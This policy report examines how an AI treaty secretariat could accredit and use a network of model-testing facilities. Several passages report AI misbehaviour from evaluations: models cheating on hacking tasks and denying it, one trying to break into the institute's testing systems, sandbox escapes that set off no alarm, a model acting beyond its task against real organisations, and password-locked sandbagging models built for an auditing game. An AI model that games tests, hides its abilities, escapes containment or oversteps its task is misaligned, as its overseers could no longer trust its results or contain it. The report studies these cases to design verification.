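Some failures in the hacking tests were the testers' fault. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of the ten attempts at it to fail. In another, the agent could not download a file because of how the testers had set up its virtual machine. Signs of such problems appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, and better models probably would have solved them, but the scores may be too low. A treaty facility would have to show that each task was solvable before it counted a failure.

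Models can also pass a test without having the ability it measures. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it. In one case UK AISI describes, staff had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The institute's software for spotting cheating misses some cases, so its counts are minimums.

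Choosing which runs to count can change a result as much as any of these errors. In a December 2026 experiment by the same institute, researchers told models to escape from weakly protected simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm. But the model refused in 64% of its runs, and the institute left these out. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there. The 45% is a better measure of the model's ability to escape undetected, while the 16% is a better measure of how often it would do so if asked.

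Testers find many of these problems by reading logs, which may be getting less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people follow what a model is doing are weakening. One reason is that models can do more without writing down their working. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only 6-minute problems.

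The final report would also be harder to publish than a laboratory's. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's AI institute, argues that testers should disclose enough for others to understand and trust the results. But the institute would withhold sensitive material such as chemical, biological and hacking tasks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Publishing such tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their next model on them. A government that rejected a finding could therefore complain that it could not check the evidence, as Russia did about the Salisbury spectra. Showing the tasks to a few of that government's experts under supervision might be a workable compromise.

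### A proficiency test for testers

The joint exercises compared teams with each other, because nobody knew the model's true abilities. A proficiency test like those of the OPCW or CTBTO would need a reference model, one whose abilities the organiser knows because somebody trained them in or removed them.

The closest thing so far is a game that Taylor, Black and colleagues ran at the British institute with partners (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Sandbagging means a model hides what it can do. One team prepared five models, all based on the same open model, and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The password had to raise the score by at least ten percentage points, to prove that the ability was there. The other three models did not sandbag, but the team gave some of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives,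 to mislead the testers.

A second team of three or four people, who did not know how the models had been made, had to find the ones that were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do. In the first phase, they had 160 hours of staff time and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the other three, so they classified one of the five correctly. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

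The sample is so small that someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from ten models, including those from a practice game, and one team of testers. Still, the OPCW punishes false accusations more severely than any other error, and this team would have failed outright under its rules.

The game also had a more encouraging result for a treaty facility. When the testers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, it showed its full ability. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so the method was poor at identifying which ones were. That would not matter to a secretariat that only wanted to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities locked by a password may be easier to bring out than ones that a model hides for its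 own reasons.

A secretariat that wanted to turn this into a regular test could easily certify that a reference model has a hidden ability, because the organiser has the password. Certifying that a model lacks an ability is harder, because training meant to remove it may only have hidden it. The organiser could avoid this problem by testing for an invented skill, such as solving a cipher that it had made up, and using a model that had never seen the cipher as the blank. Finding the skill would not prove that a facility could find a dangerous one, but the organiser could send the test to every applicant without helping anybody build a weapon.

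Each test would also need more than five models. A facility that classified each model correctly only 55% of the time would still get all five right about one time in twenty. Getting 20 out of 20 would rule out accuracy below about 86% with 95% confidence. At the 48 staff hours per model allowed in the British game, 20 models would take 960 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. A well-funded institute could do this, but perhaps not every year.

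Unlike reference particles, reference models can be copied exactly, so the organiser can send every facility the same sample. But a model can be used to assess facilities only while its secret is kept. Taylor and colleagues have published theirs, so their models are now suitable only for practice.

### Where the weights stay

A facility can test a model through an interface, at the developer's site or on its own premises. These options differ mainly in who holds the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

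| | Through an interface | At the developer's site | In a secure government facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay with the developer | Stay with the developer | A copy leaves the developer |
| What testers can do | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes more | As much as the developer allows, possibly including training | Anything, including training and examining the weights |
| Main risk to the developer | Small | Testers learn its secrets | Theft of the model |
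| What testers take on trust | That the right model is answering | The developer's machines and records | That the copy matches the model in use |

Testing through an interface is the cheapest option, but testers can't see what is behind it. NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different abilities, and recommends checking a few results against published scores. That would catch accidental differences, but a cheating government could supply both the weaker model and the scores. The developer can also see every question unless the two sides agree on some technical protection.

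Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for testers at the developer's site with the same access as employees. Apollo, a company that tests AI models, says testers have often received only the final version, shortly before release. Some serious risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo is trying to become an embedded tester, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about timing is sound. That argument would also apply to a treaty that banned an ability, since the ban would presumably start when a model gained that ability.

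According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies have committed to giving outside testers access to their operations. Such commitments are easy to drop. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without sending it to the institute, the first time it had done so. Under a treaty, access would have to be an obligation, as it is under a safeguards agreement.

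A government facility gives testers the most control, but it has to contain the model as well as guard it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off, as they usually have to be when testers measure ability. The institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had restricted internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, and that it could resume most testing. Many secretariats would find it hard to approve a facility soon after such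 an incident, but few institutes have more experience of these tests.

Theft is the other danger. Someone who steals the weights from a facility has the whole model, whereas a laboratory that loses half a filter loses only some evidence. The theft may go unnoticed because the original stays in place. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one small drive. Each extra copy adds to the risk of theft from the developer. If every facility had an independent 2% chance of theft in a given year, an arbitrary figure, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10% with five facilities and 18% with ten. If the facilities used the same software, a single flaw might expose all of them at once. After a test, a facility can delete its copy but can't easily prove that it kept no other.

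The treaty networks' practice of sending one sample to two laboratories would suit models poorly because it would require a second copy. A secretariat could instead keep a single copy at one guarded site and have teams from two countries test it there, one after the other, without seeing each other's results. This would still provide a second opinion, although both teams would depend on the same machines. The facility could also calculate a hash of the weights so that inspectors could later check whether the developer was using the model that had passed.

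The sealed cluster that researchers propose for compute audits would suit model testing less well, because testers need to read long logs to find out why a model failed and what to try next, and they would have to do so inside the cluster.

### Whether a model can be anonymous

The IAEA removes the names of the country and site from a swipe sample before an analyst sees it. Published reports can hide a model's identity from readers in a similar way, but this doesn't hide it from the people who test the model. Seah and colleagues refer to their models by letter, and the British institute's December 2026 results include a model code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute did not disclose.

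The testers in the sandbagging game were blind to how each model had been made. This was fairly easy to arrange because all five came from the same original and the game was about the differences between them. Hiding the origin of the most advanced models would be harder. They come from only a handful of developers, and each model has its own style and format for using tools, and often identifies itself by name. An experienced tester would probably recognise one within minutes. A developer could train the model to hide these signs, but that might change its abilities.

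Anonymity would also make the test worse. NAAIMES notes that a model's poor response to one prompt reveals little about what it could do with a better one. Good testers therefore adapt their methods to the model, which is faster if they know which model it is. Not knowing which country a sample came from hinders a uranium analyst much less.

A facility could still hide a model's identity from the people who grade its answers. One group would run the tests, and another would score the answers after software had removed names and other obvious signs of their source. The secretariat could also mix reference models with the models being tested, so that testers who thought they recognised a rival's model could not be certain. The reference models would be convincing only if they were about as capable as the models being tested, and only the developers could make such models.

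## Which AI testing bodies exist now

Several organisations already run the kinds of tests a treaty facility would need, and a secretariat would probably look among them for its first network laboratories. Most are government institutes or private companies, and a few schemes have begun to accredit the companies. But nearly all of these organisations test only what developers choose to hand over or publish.

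### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the science ministry. It says it tests leading models before release, advises British and allied governments, and has more than £15 million for research grants. It will receive another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That increase alone exceeds the €77 million the IAEA spent rebuilding its safeguards laboratories. Funding therefore seems to be a smaller problem than access to models, which developers can withhold, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

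The AI Security Institute doesn't need permission to test a model whose developer has published the weights. It found that two such Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The American centre has assessed both models too. These tests are the closest any government has come to testing a rival's models in its own laboratory, but the approach would not help much against a cheating state, which would be unlikely to publish the weights of a banned model. China also took no part in the tests and has no particular reason to accept the results.

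The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and chemical weapons. In 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

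Two of the centre's duties would make it an awkward member of an international network. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it assesses the models of "adversaries", including for hidden backdoors. It also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The nuclear networks admit weapons laboratories, but they also admit the laboratories of rival states and send important samples to more than one country. No comparable check applies to what the American centre could report about a Chinese model.

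The centre's place within the government is unsettled. It is tiny, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still contributes to guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft advice about measuring uplift, which is how much a model helps people beyond what they could do without it.

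In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that three senior officials at the US AI testing centre would move to the White House. The commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor co-ordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. By November, some of the centre's officials had been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

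American tests of AI models' hacking ability are even more secretive. An executive order of June 2026 directed national security agencies to build a classified test. The government asks developers for up to 30 days of early access to models that score above a secret threshold. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the agencies could catch a mistake.

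The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking ability in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The OPCW, by contrast, publishes its criteria and every laboratory's grade. A secret threshold may keep developers from training a model to score just below it, but without seeing it, other governments cannot tell what a pass means.

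In June a US House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In October Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (CyberScoop, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026).

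Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to the most capable general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to test them. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the closest any existing body has to an inspector's right of entry. But they apply only to models on the European market, and the Act exempts systems used purely for military or national security purposes, which a treaty would probably need to cover.

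### The international network

The national institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in late 2025. Britain then became its co-ordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI listed the same members after the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul.

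NAAIMES has some of what a laboratory network needs. Its members run the same tests on the same models, compare their methods and have written a joint guide for outside testers. They plan more guidance, especially on agents. But nobody grades the members, and apparently they can join without passing a test and cannot be suspended for poor work, such as badly wrong results in a joint exercise.

NAAIMES members are mostly allies or partners of the United States, whereas the IAEA's network includes Chinese and Russian laboratories. A finding against China by two NAAIMES institutes would therefore raise the same doubts about impartiality as a finding against Russia by two NATO laboratories, and so would a finding that cleared an American company.

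Much of the institutes' advice is for testers who are mainly short of time. The French institute, INESIA, recommends that testers with limited resources first identify the decision their work will inform, then run light tests and go deeper only if those find something. This makes sense for an ordinary product, but a government hiding a model's ability would try to pass the light tests. A treaty facility would therefore have to fully test some models chosen at random, whatever their first results.

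### Chinese institutions

China has no single counterpart to the British or American institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, represents existing Chinese organisations internationally. They include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. Members do their own research and testing, and the Chinese state provides most of their funding.

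The Chinese government has more power over developers than the British and American governments do. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess the security of services that could influence public opinion and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. These assessments mostly cover a model's output, including politically forbidden content, so they are only partly relevant to a treaty about hacking or weapons. However, the regulator could use its power over developers to secure access for other tests.

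A secretariat could probably find competent testers in China. But Chinese testers and NAAIMES members have not formally examined each other's work, since no Chinese team took part in the three NAAIMES exercises. The OPCW can tell any member how Chinese and American laboratories did on identical samples, but no one can make that comparison for AI testers.

### Companies and non-profits

Private testers work for developers, governments and businesses that use AI. Apollo Research has tested models for several developers and wants to place its staff inside those companies. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks, takes no payment from developers for its tests and relies largely on donations. But it still needs developers to let it use their unreleased models for free. A tester that publishes a damaging result may wait longer for its next invitation to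 test a model, even if no developer threatens it.

Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for governments and businesses, has a joint research agreement with CAISSI, and in October 2026 it released a chemistry test called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since the same process may make a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

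Scale kept DualChem's questions secret so that no model could have seen them in training. That makes DualChem a candidate for a shared test, in which several facilities give one model the same questions. With 600 questions, a score near 67% has a standard error of about two percentage points. If two teams got scores ten points apart, chance would be an unlikely explanation, so they would have to look for a difference in method. The need for secrecy would limit the exercise, though, because each additional team could leak the questions.

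According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), NIST began a similar programme in July. The programme grades models on data that only NIST holds. DualChem and the NIST programme both examine models rather than testers, so neither could serve as a proficiency test.

Scale also has a conflict of interest, because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. The government limits the conflict by choosing the subject and drawing the conclusions. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Treaty secretariats divide the work similarly, but they don't usually buy samples from a company with a stake in the result.

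Public bodies can become dependent on developers too. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million worth of free model use from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's job is not to oversee those companies, but if a testing institute accepted help on that scale, a foreign government would cite it when disputing a result.

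A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would remove this dependence in the United States. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards for testing advanced models. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money. They already have secure buildings and staff with experience of AI and cybersecurity. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

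This addresses the conflict between testers and developers well, but it worsens the conflict between states. An institute that depends on the Defense Department may be willing to fail an American company's model, and China may still not accept it as a judge of Chinese models. A commercial tester with customers in many countries might be acceptable to China but unwilling to fail an American company's model. Treaty networks address the conflict between states by using laboratories in several countries. AI testing bodies so far have no shared arrangement that includes both the United States and China.

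### Accreditation for testers

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme is the most direct attempt to approve testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, announced it in May 2026 and expected to start in the third quarter, but it launched on 14 October. The first five accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*).

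The AI Verify Foundation checks whether a firm can deliver the testing services it claims to offer, using published guidelines such as Singapore's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. According to its *AI Tester Accreditation*, the foundation also looks at the firm's finances, capacity and track record, including its commitment to doing business in Singapore. Applying is free. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must reapply.

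The programme resembles the IAEA's qualification of laboratories in that it accredits a firm only for specific kinds of testing. The authority's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, warned that an accredited firm cannot necessarily test every AI system (AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026)). The yearly renewal is stricter than the CTBTO's three-year visits, at least on paper, but the published criteria don't mention a proficiency test.

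The foundation also helps accredited firms find customers, since it wants to build an industry. That is reasonable for a young market, but it means the foundation both promotes the firms and decides whether they keep their accreditation. Withdrawing accreditation from one of only five firms would set back its own programme. The OPCW had a similar problem when it had only seven designated laboratories, and it responded by softening the penalty for a bad grade.

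Other accreditation concerns how companies manage AI. In November 2025, after a pilot, the British national accreditation body (UKAS) accredited BSI, a British standards and certification company, to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2025). BSI also has accreditation from the Dutch body. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI and follows them, but it does not measure what any model can do.

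ISO/IEC 17025, which the OPCW requires, would suit a testing facility better because it covers the competence of laboratories. Assessors could apply it to AI tests, but they accredit a laboratory for stated methods, and testers have few settled methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Singapore has proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that might supply some. It covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. A standard method could still miss an ability that a cleverer tester would find.

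The EU's AI Act creates another kind of assessor, the notified body. Member states appoint these organisations to check certain high-risk products, such as some biometric systems, and can suspend or withdraw the appointment if a body no longer meets the requirements. Most notified bodies will check products against European law rather than test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.

| Testing body | Outside accreditation | Shared tests | Sanction for poor work | Acceptance by rival states |
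|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES institutes | Not required for membership | Joint exercises without grades | No formal one | No Chinese or Russian member |
| Chinese institutes | No scheme shared with NAAIMES | None with NAAIMES | No international one | Not tested |
| Companies and non-profits | Optional | Occasional | Loss of customers or access | Depends on the customer |
| Singapore's accredited firms | Yes, by a government-owned foundation | Not in the published criteria | Accreditation can lapse after a year | Not designed for this |
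| Certifiers such as BSI | Yes, by national accreditation bodies | Not of models | Loss of accreditation | International standard, but for company management |
| EU notified bodies | Member states appoint them | Not of the most advanced models | Suspension or withdrawal | EU law only |
| OPCW laboratories, for comparison | Yes, usually to ISO/IEC 17025 | Graded tests, normally every year | Suspension or loss of designation | Laboratories in rival states |

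### Customers and cheating states

A business that hires an accredited tester usually wants to find faults before its customers do, so it has a reason to supply the right system and describe it honestly. The tester can then concentrate on testing it. A treaty facility would also have to check whether the model it received was the one the developer was using, whether someone had trained it to hide an ability, and whether a more capable model existed elsewhere.

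The AI Verify Foundation notes that an assessment under Singapore's scheme covers an agreed scope at the time of testing, not later changes. A company that changes its product can order another test, but a cheating government could agree to a narrow scope, pass, and then train the model further. The voluntary American and British tests have the same weakness, since a developer can decide which version to submit and when.

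Most existing bodies, including government institutes and private testers, mostly measure what AI models can do, which is harder for outsiders to verify than facts such as how much computing a developer uses. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief on what outsiders could verify about advanced AI, written by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, an independent panel. The board thought that outsiders might soon be able to verify how much computing a developer uses, where its equipment is, where its training data came from and whether it follows safety procedures. It was less hopeful about abilities, because the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are too immature to establish reliably what it can do. The few groups developing compute audits, such as Lucid and Amodo, are still building and testing their first systems.

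## How an AI verification secretariat could build a network

Several groups have published plans for an international AI agreement, but most of the plans do not settle which laboratories would do the testing.

The fullest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed, and monitor runs above 10^22. The coalition's permanent staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would check compliance and test models on its own premises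 or in monitored data centres. The draft does not provide for accredited outside laboratories. Instead, American and Chinese inspectors would provide the second opinion, as both would have to approve each monitored run in writing at the site before it could start.

That may be enough for the draft's model tests, which are meant to show whether the computing limits need to change. It seems too little to support an accusation, because the draft would let a member, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb another state's data centres on "credible evidence" that the state was trying to build superintelligence. The OPCW sent the Salisbury samples to four laboratories when the stakes were much lower than an air strike.

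*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Its summary proposes international institutions and a "metrology of intelligence" (a science of measuring intelligence), but it does not propose laboratories to do the measuring.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) covers human audits, records that are hard to fake, hardware checks and whistleblower protection. It also suggests neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together, but it has no scheme for accrediting laboratories. The board finds hardware checks attractive because it may be hard to find one auditor whom everybody trusts.

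*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions and discusses three in detail. It rates the feasibility of a shared database of public information as high, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission, and that of voluntary reporting by developers as medium. It rates compulsory lists of a data centre's hardware as low, because they need a central body with the power to demand them. The network of laboratories is not among the three, but it would presumably rate low for the same reason.

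*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) comes closest to proposing a laboratory network. It reviews earlier plans and recommends a treaty with compulsory audits above a computing threshold, which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee. NAAIMES, the network that now links such institutes, has no entry test and no way to suspend a member, so the plan would still need rules like those the IAEA, the CTBTO and the OPCW have developed.

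### Who may join, and for what work

The OPCW's system, which lets new laboratories qualify by passing tests, suits AI better than a fixed list like the test ban treaty's. A fixed list would reassure rivals, but AI testing firms appear, merge and close within a few years, and negotiators could not keep rewriting a treaty to match.

Without other limits, an open rule would probably fill the network with American and British institutes, which have the most money and experience. Limiting each state to two facilities would prevent that in a network of twelve, although the secretariat would have to turn away some good candidates. The secretariat should also exclude any facility that a developer partly owns. Most treaty laboratories belong to governments or public institutes, but many AI testers are companies, and a developer can buy a large share of one, as Meta did with Scale AI.

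Taiwan would need a special arrangement. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so some of the people best able to compare a chip with its design are in Taiwan, but China would not accept Taiwan as a member state. The IAEA has faced the same difficulty, and Scher and colleagues point out that it inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. A similar agreement might let a Taiwanese laboratory examine chips, though China would be very unlikely to let it judge Chinese data centres.

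An AI secretariat could copy, almost unchanged, the IAEA's practice of qualifying a laboratory only for the work it was tested on. It would need at least three separate approvals, for re-running declared computing, testing models and examining chips, because these jobs require very different skills. An engineer who understands rounding errors may know nothing about breaking into a network, and neither skill helps with stripping a chip layer by layer. Approval to test models would also have to be split by subject, since a good hacking team may know no biology.

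The secretariat would need to change how long an approval lasts. Uranium behaves as it did when the IAEA's network began, but a facility's ability to re-run work on one generation of chips is little evidence that it can do so on the next. Each approval could name the types of chip it covers and lapse after a year unless the facility passes another test.

### The entry test

For compute audits, the secretariat could copy the OPCW's proficiency test quite closely. It would send every candidate the same sealed set of computing records, some of which it had falsified, and grade each candidate on which falsified records it found.

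The OPCW's rule that a single false positive means failure would not survive the move, however. Suppose the test contains 200 honest segments of computing and rounding differences make 1% of honest segments look false. The chance that a perfectly competent facility raises at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

Nearly every good candidate would fail. If facilities could re-run each suspicious segment on different equipment, and the errors were independent, a good candidate's chance of failing would drop to about 2%. If half of the false alarms had a cause common to both sets of equipment, the chance would still be about 63%. The secretariat would therefore have to measure how many false alarms honest data produces, then announce before the test how many it will tolerate.

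The secretariat could test model testers before admitting them to the network, using reference models with deliberately planted skills. Passing this test would be weaker evidence of competence than an A grade is for a chemical laboratory.

Both kinds of facility would also need to be tested on security. The OPCW tests how laboratories document custody of samples as well as how they analyse them, and an AI secretariat could give a candidate a worthless model to guard and pay a team of hackers to try to steal it. This might be the most useful test, because a facility that leaked a model would do more harm than one that produced a poor report, by helping to spread what the treaty was meant to contain.

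### Two captured facilities out of twelve

The CTBTO's random draw is worth keeping, but the secretariat would often be drawing teams of people, because the records and the weights may have to stay where they are. The inspected government could then interfere in a new way, by refusing visas after the draw to anyone it disliked, much as Iran withdrew its approval of experienced IAEA inspectors in 2023. A refused visa should therefore use up one of the government's exclusions.

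A hypothetical case shows what the draw can achieve. The secretariat has approved twelve facilities for compute audits, two of which secretly take orders from the state under inspection. That state may exclude a quarter of the facilities, as the host of a CTBTO station may, so it excludes three honest ones. Nine remain in the draw, including the two that the state controls.

If the secretariat sends each case to one facility, the chance of a captured one is 2/9, or 22%. If it sends each case to two, the chance that both are captured is:

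2/9 × 1/8 = 1/36 ≈ 3%

That is a large improvement, but the chance that neither facility is captured is only 7/9 × 6/8, or 58%. In the other 42% of cases, at least one is working for the inspected state. Exactly one is captured in 39% of all cases, and if there is then a violation to hide, the two reports will conflict and the secretariat will need a referee.

The obvious way to settle a disagreement between the two facilities is to draw a third from the same pool. One of the seven remaining facilities is captured, so the third would be captured in one-seventh of these disputes. A majority of the three would then clear the guilty state in 39% × 1/7, or nearly 6%, of all cases, in addition to the 3% in which the first two facilities both falsely cleared it.

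| Arrangement | Chance that a violation is covered up |
|---|---|
| One facility | 22% |
| Two facilities, with a third from the draw as referee | 8% |
| Two facilities, with an honest laboratory of the secretariat as referee | 3% |

The secretariat can therefore reduce the risk further by running its own laboratory, provided that laboratory is honest and competent. Without one, it would do better to publish a disagreement as unresolved than to let a majority decide it.

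These figures are for a single case. A large training run lasts months, and if the secretariat audited it three times, drawing a new pair of facilities each time, the chance that all three pairs were captured would be 1 in 46,656. The figures also assume that honest facilities never make mistakes. In practice, honest pairs would sometimes disagree too, which would help a captured facility pass off a false report as a mistake.

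Capture matters less in a model test because the referee can repeat any successful attack that an honest facility reports. Only negative results would need the full procedure.

Mathematics can't settle whether 3% is low enough. The governments that negotiated over nuclear tests in 1963 could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and according to War on the Rocks, neither side's figure came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. Their treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

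### What the secretariat does itself

The captured-facility example is a reason for the secretariat to have its own laboratory, but not for it to do all the testing. In MIRI's draft, the central staff test every model themselves. This is simple and exposes secrets to fewer people, but a government that distrusts the staff can turn only to its own inspectors.

Under a division of labour closer to the IAEA's, the facilities would handle most cases. The secretariat would deal with the inspected operator, hold the sealed records, run the draw, make the reference models and combine the reports with other evidence. Its laboratory would settle disagreements. It would soon be out of practice if it did only that, so it would also need a share of the ordinary cases, perhaps one in ten.

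The secretariat would need a large technical staff to do the monitoring itself. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. It suggests making continuous monitoring of computing the main check on AI, with site visits in reserve. A laboratory network would back up both by examining cases in which the monitors had found something odd.

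### Money and suspension

The CTBTO pays its laboratories a fee per analysis, and this works because most of them would exist anyway. An AI facility would have to buy new chips every few years and compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Suppose the secretariat opened 30 cases a year and sent each to two of the twelve facilities. Each facility would handle five cases, and no institute would keep a specialist team for five fees a year. The secretariat would have to pay a yearly retainer on top of the fees.

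In MIRI's draft, the members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay the whole regular budget. This would spare poorer members the expense, but the council adopts the budget by consensus, so either country could block the network's funding after a finding it disliked. Compulsory contributions from every member, fixed for several years at a time, would be safer. OPCW laboratories or their governments pay for their own entry tests, but the contributions could cover these tests for countries that might otherwise be unable to afford them. Developers should not pay the facilities, even if that would save everyone else money.

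Temporary suspension, which the OPCW uses, suits a facility that has done badly in a test, because its staff can practise and return. If a facility may have leaked a model, the secretariat would instead have to cut off its access the same day and investigate afterwards.

The secretariat would also have to be able to suspend a powerful member's facility. Under a council that works by consensus, the United States or China could block the suspension of its own laboratory indefinitely. MIRI's draft lets the director-general tighten a computing threshold in an emergency, and the change lasts thirty days unless the council extends it. Scher and colleagues designed this power for another purpose, but applying it to facilities would at least keep a suspect one out of the draw while the council debated.

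Suspending honest facilities makes capture easier. If three honest facilities in the invented network were suspended, nine would remain, and the inspected state could exclude two more. Two of the seven left would be captured, and the chance of drawing both would rise from 3% to 5%.

### Objections

The most practical objection is that laboratories may qualify too slowly to keep up with AI. A laboratory typically needs two to five years to qualify for the IAEA's network, while developers now release important models within weeks of each other. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. At that rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 9 to 243 over two to five years, so a laboratory that began to qualify when only giant data centres mattered might finish when much smaller ones mattered too.

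A facility qualifies for a kind of work and not for a particular model, just as a nuclear laboratory can analyse a swipe sample from a plant built after the laboratory joined its network. Several government institutes already test models and could probably take an entry test within months. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a path on which the United States and China would test verification methods together before agreeing on limits. Facilities could qualify during that stage, before there was a treaty, as the CTBTO's laboratories have done while their treaty waits to enter into force.

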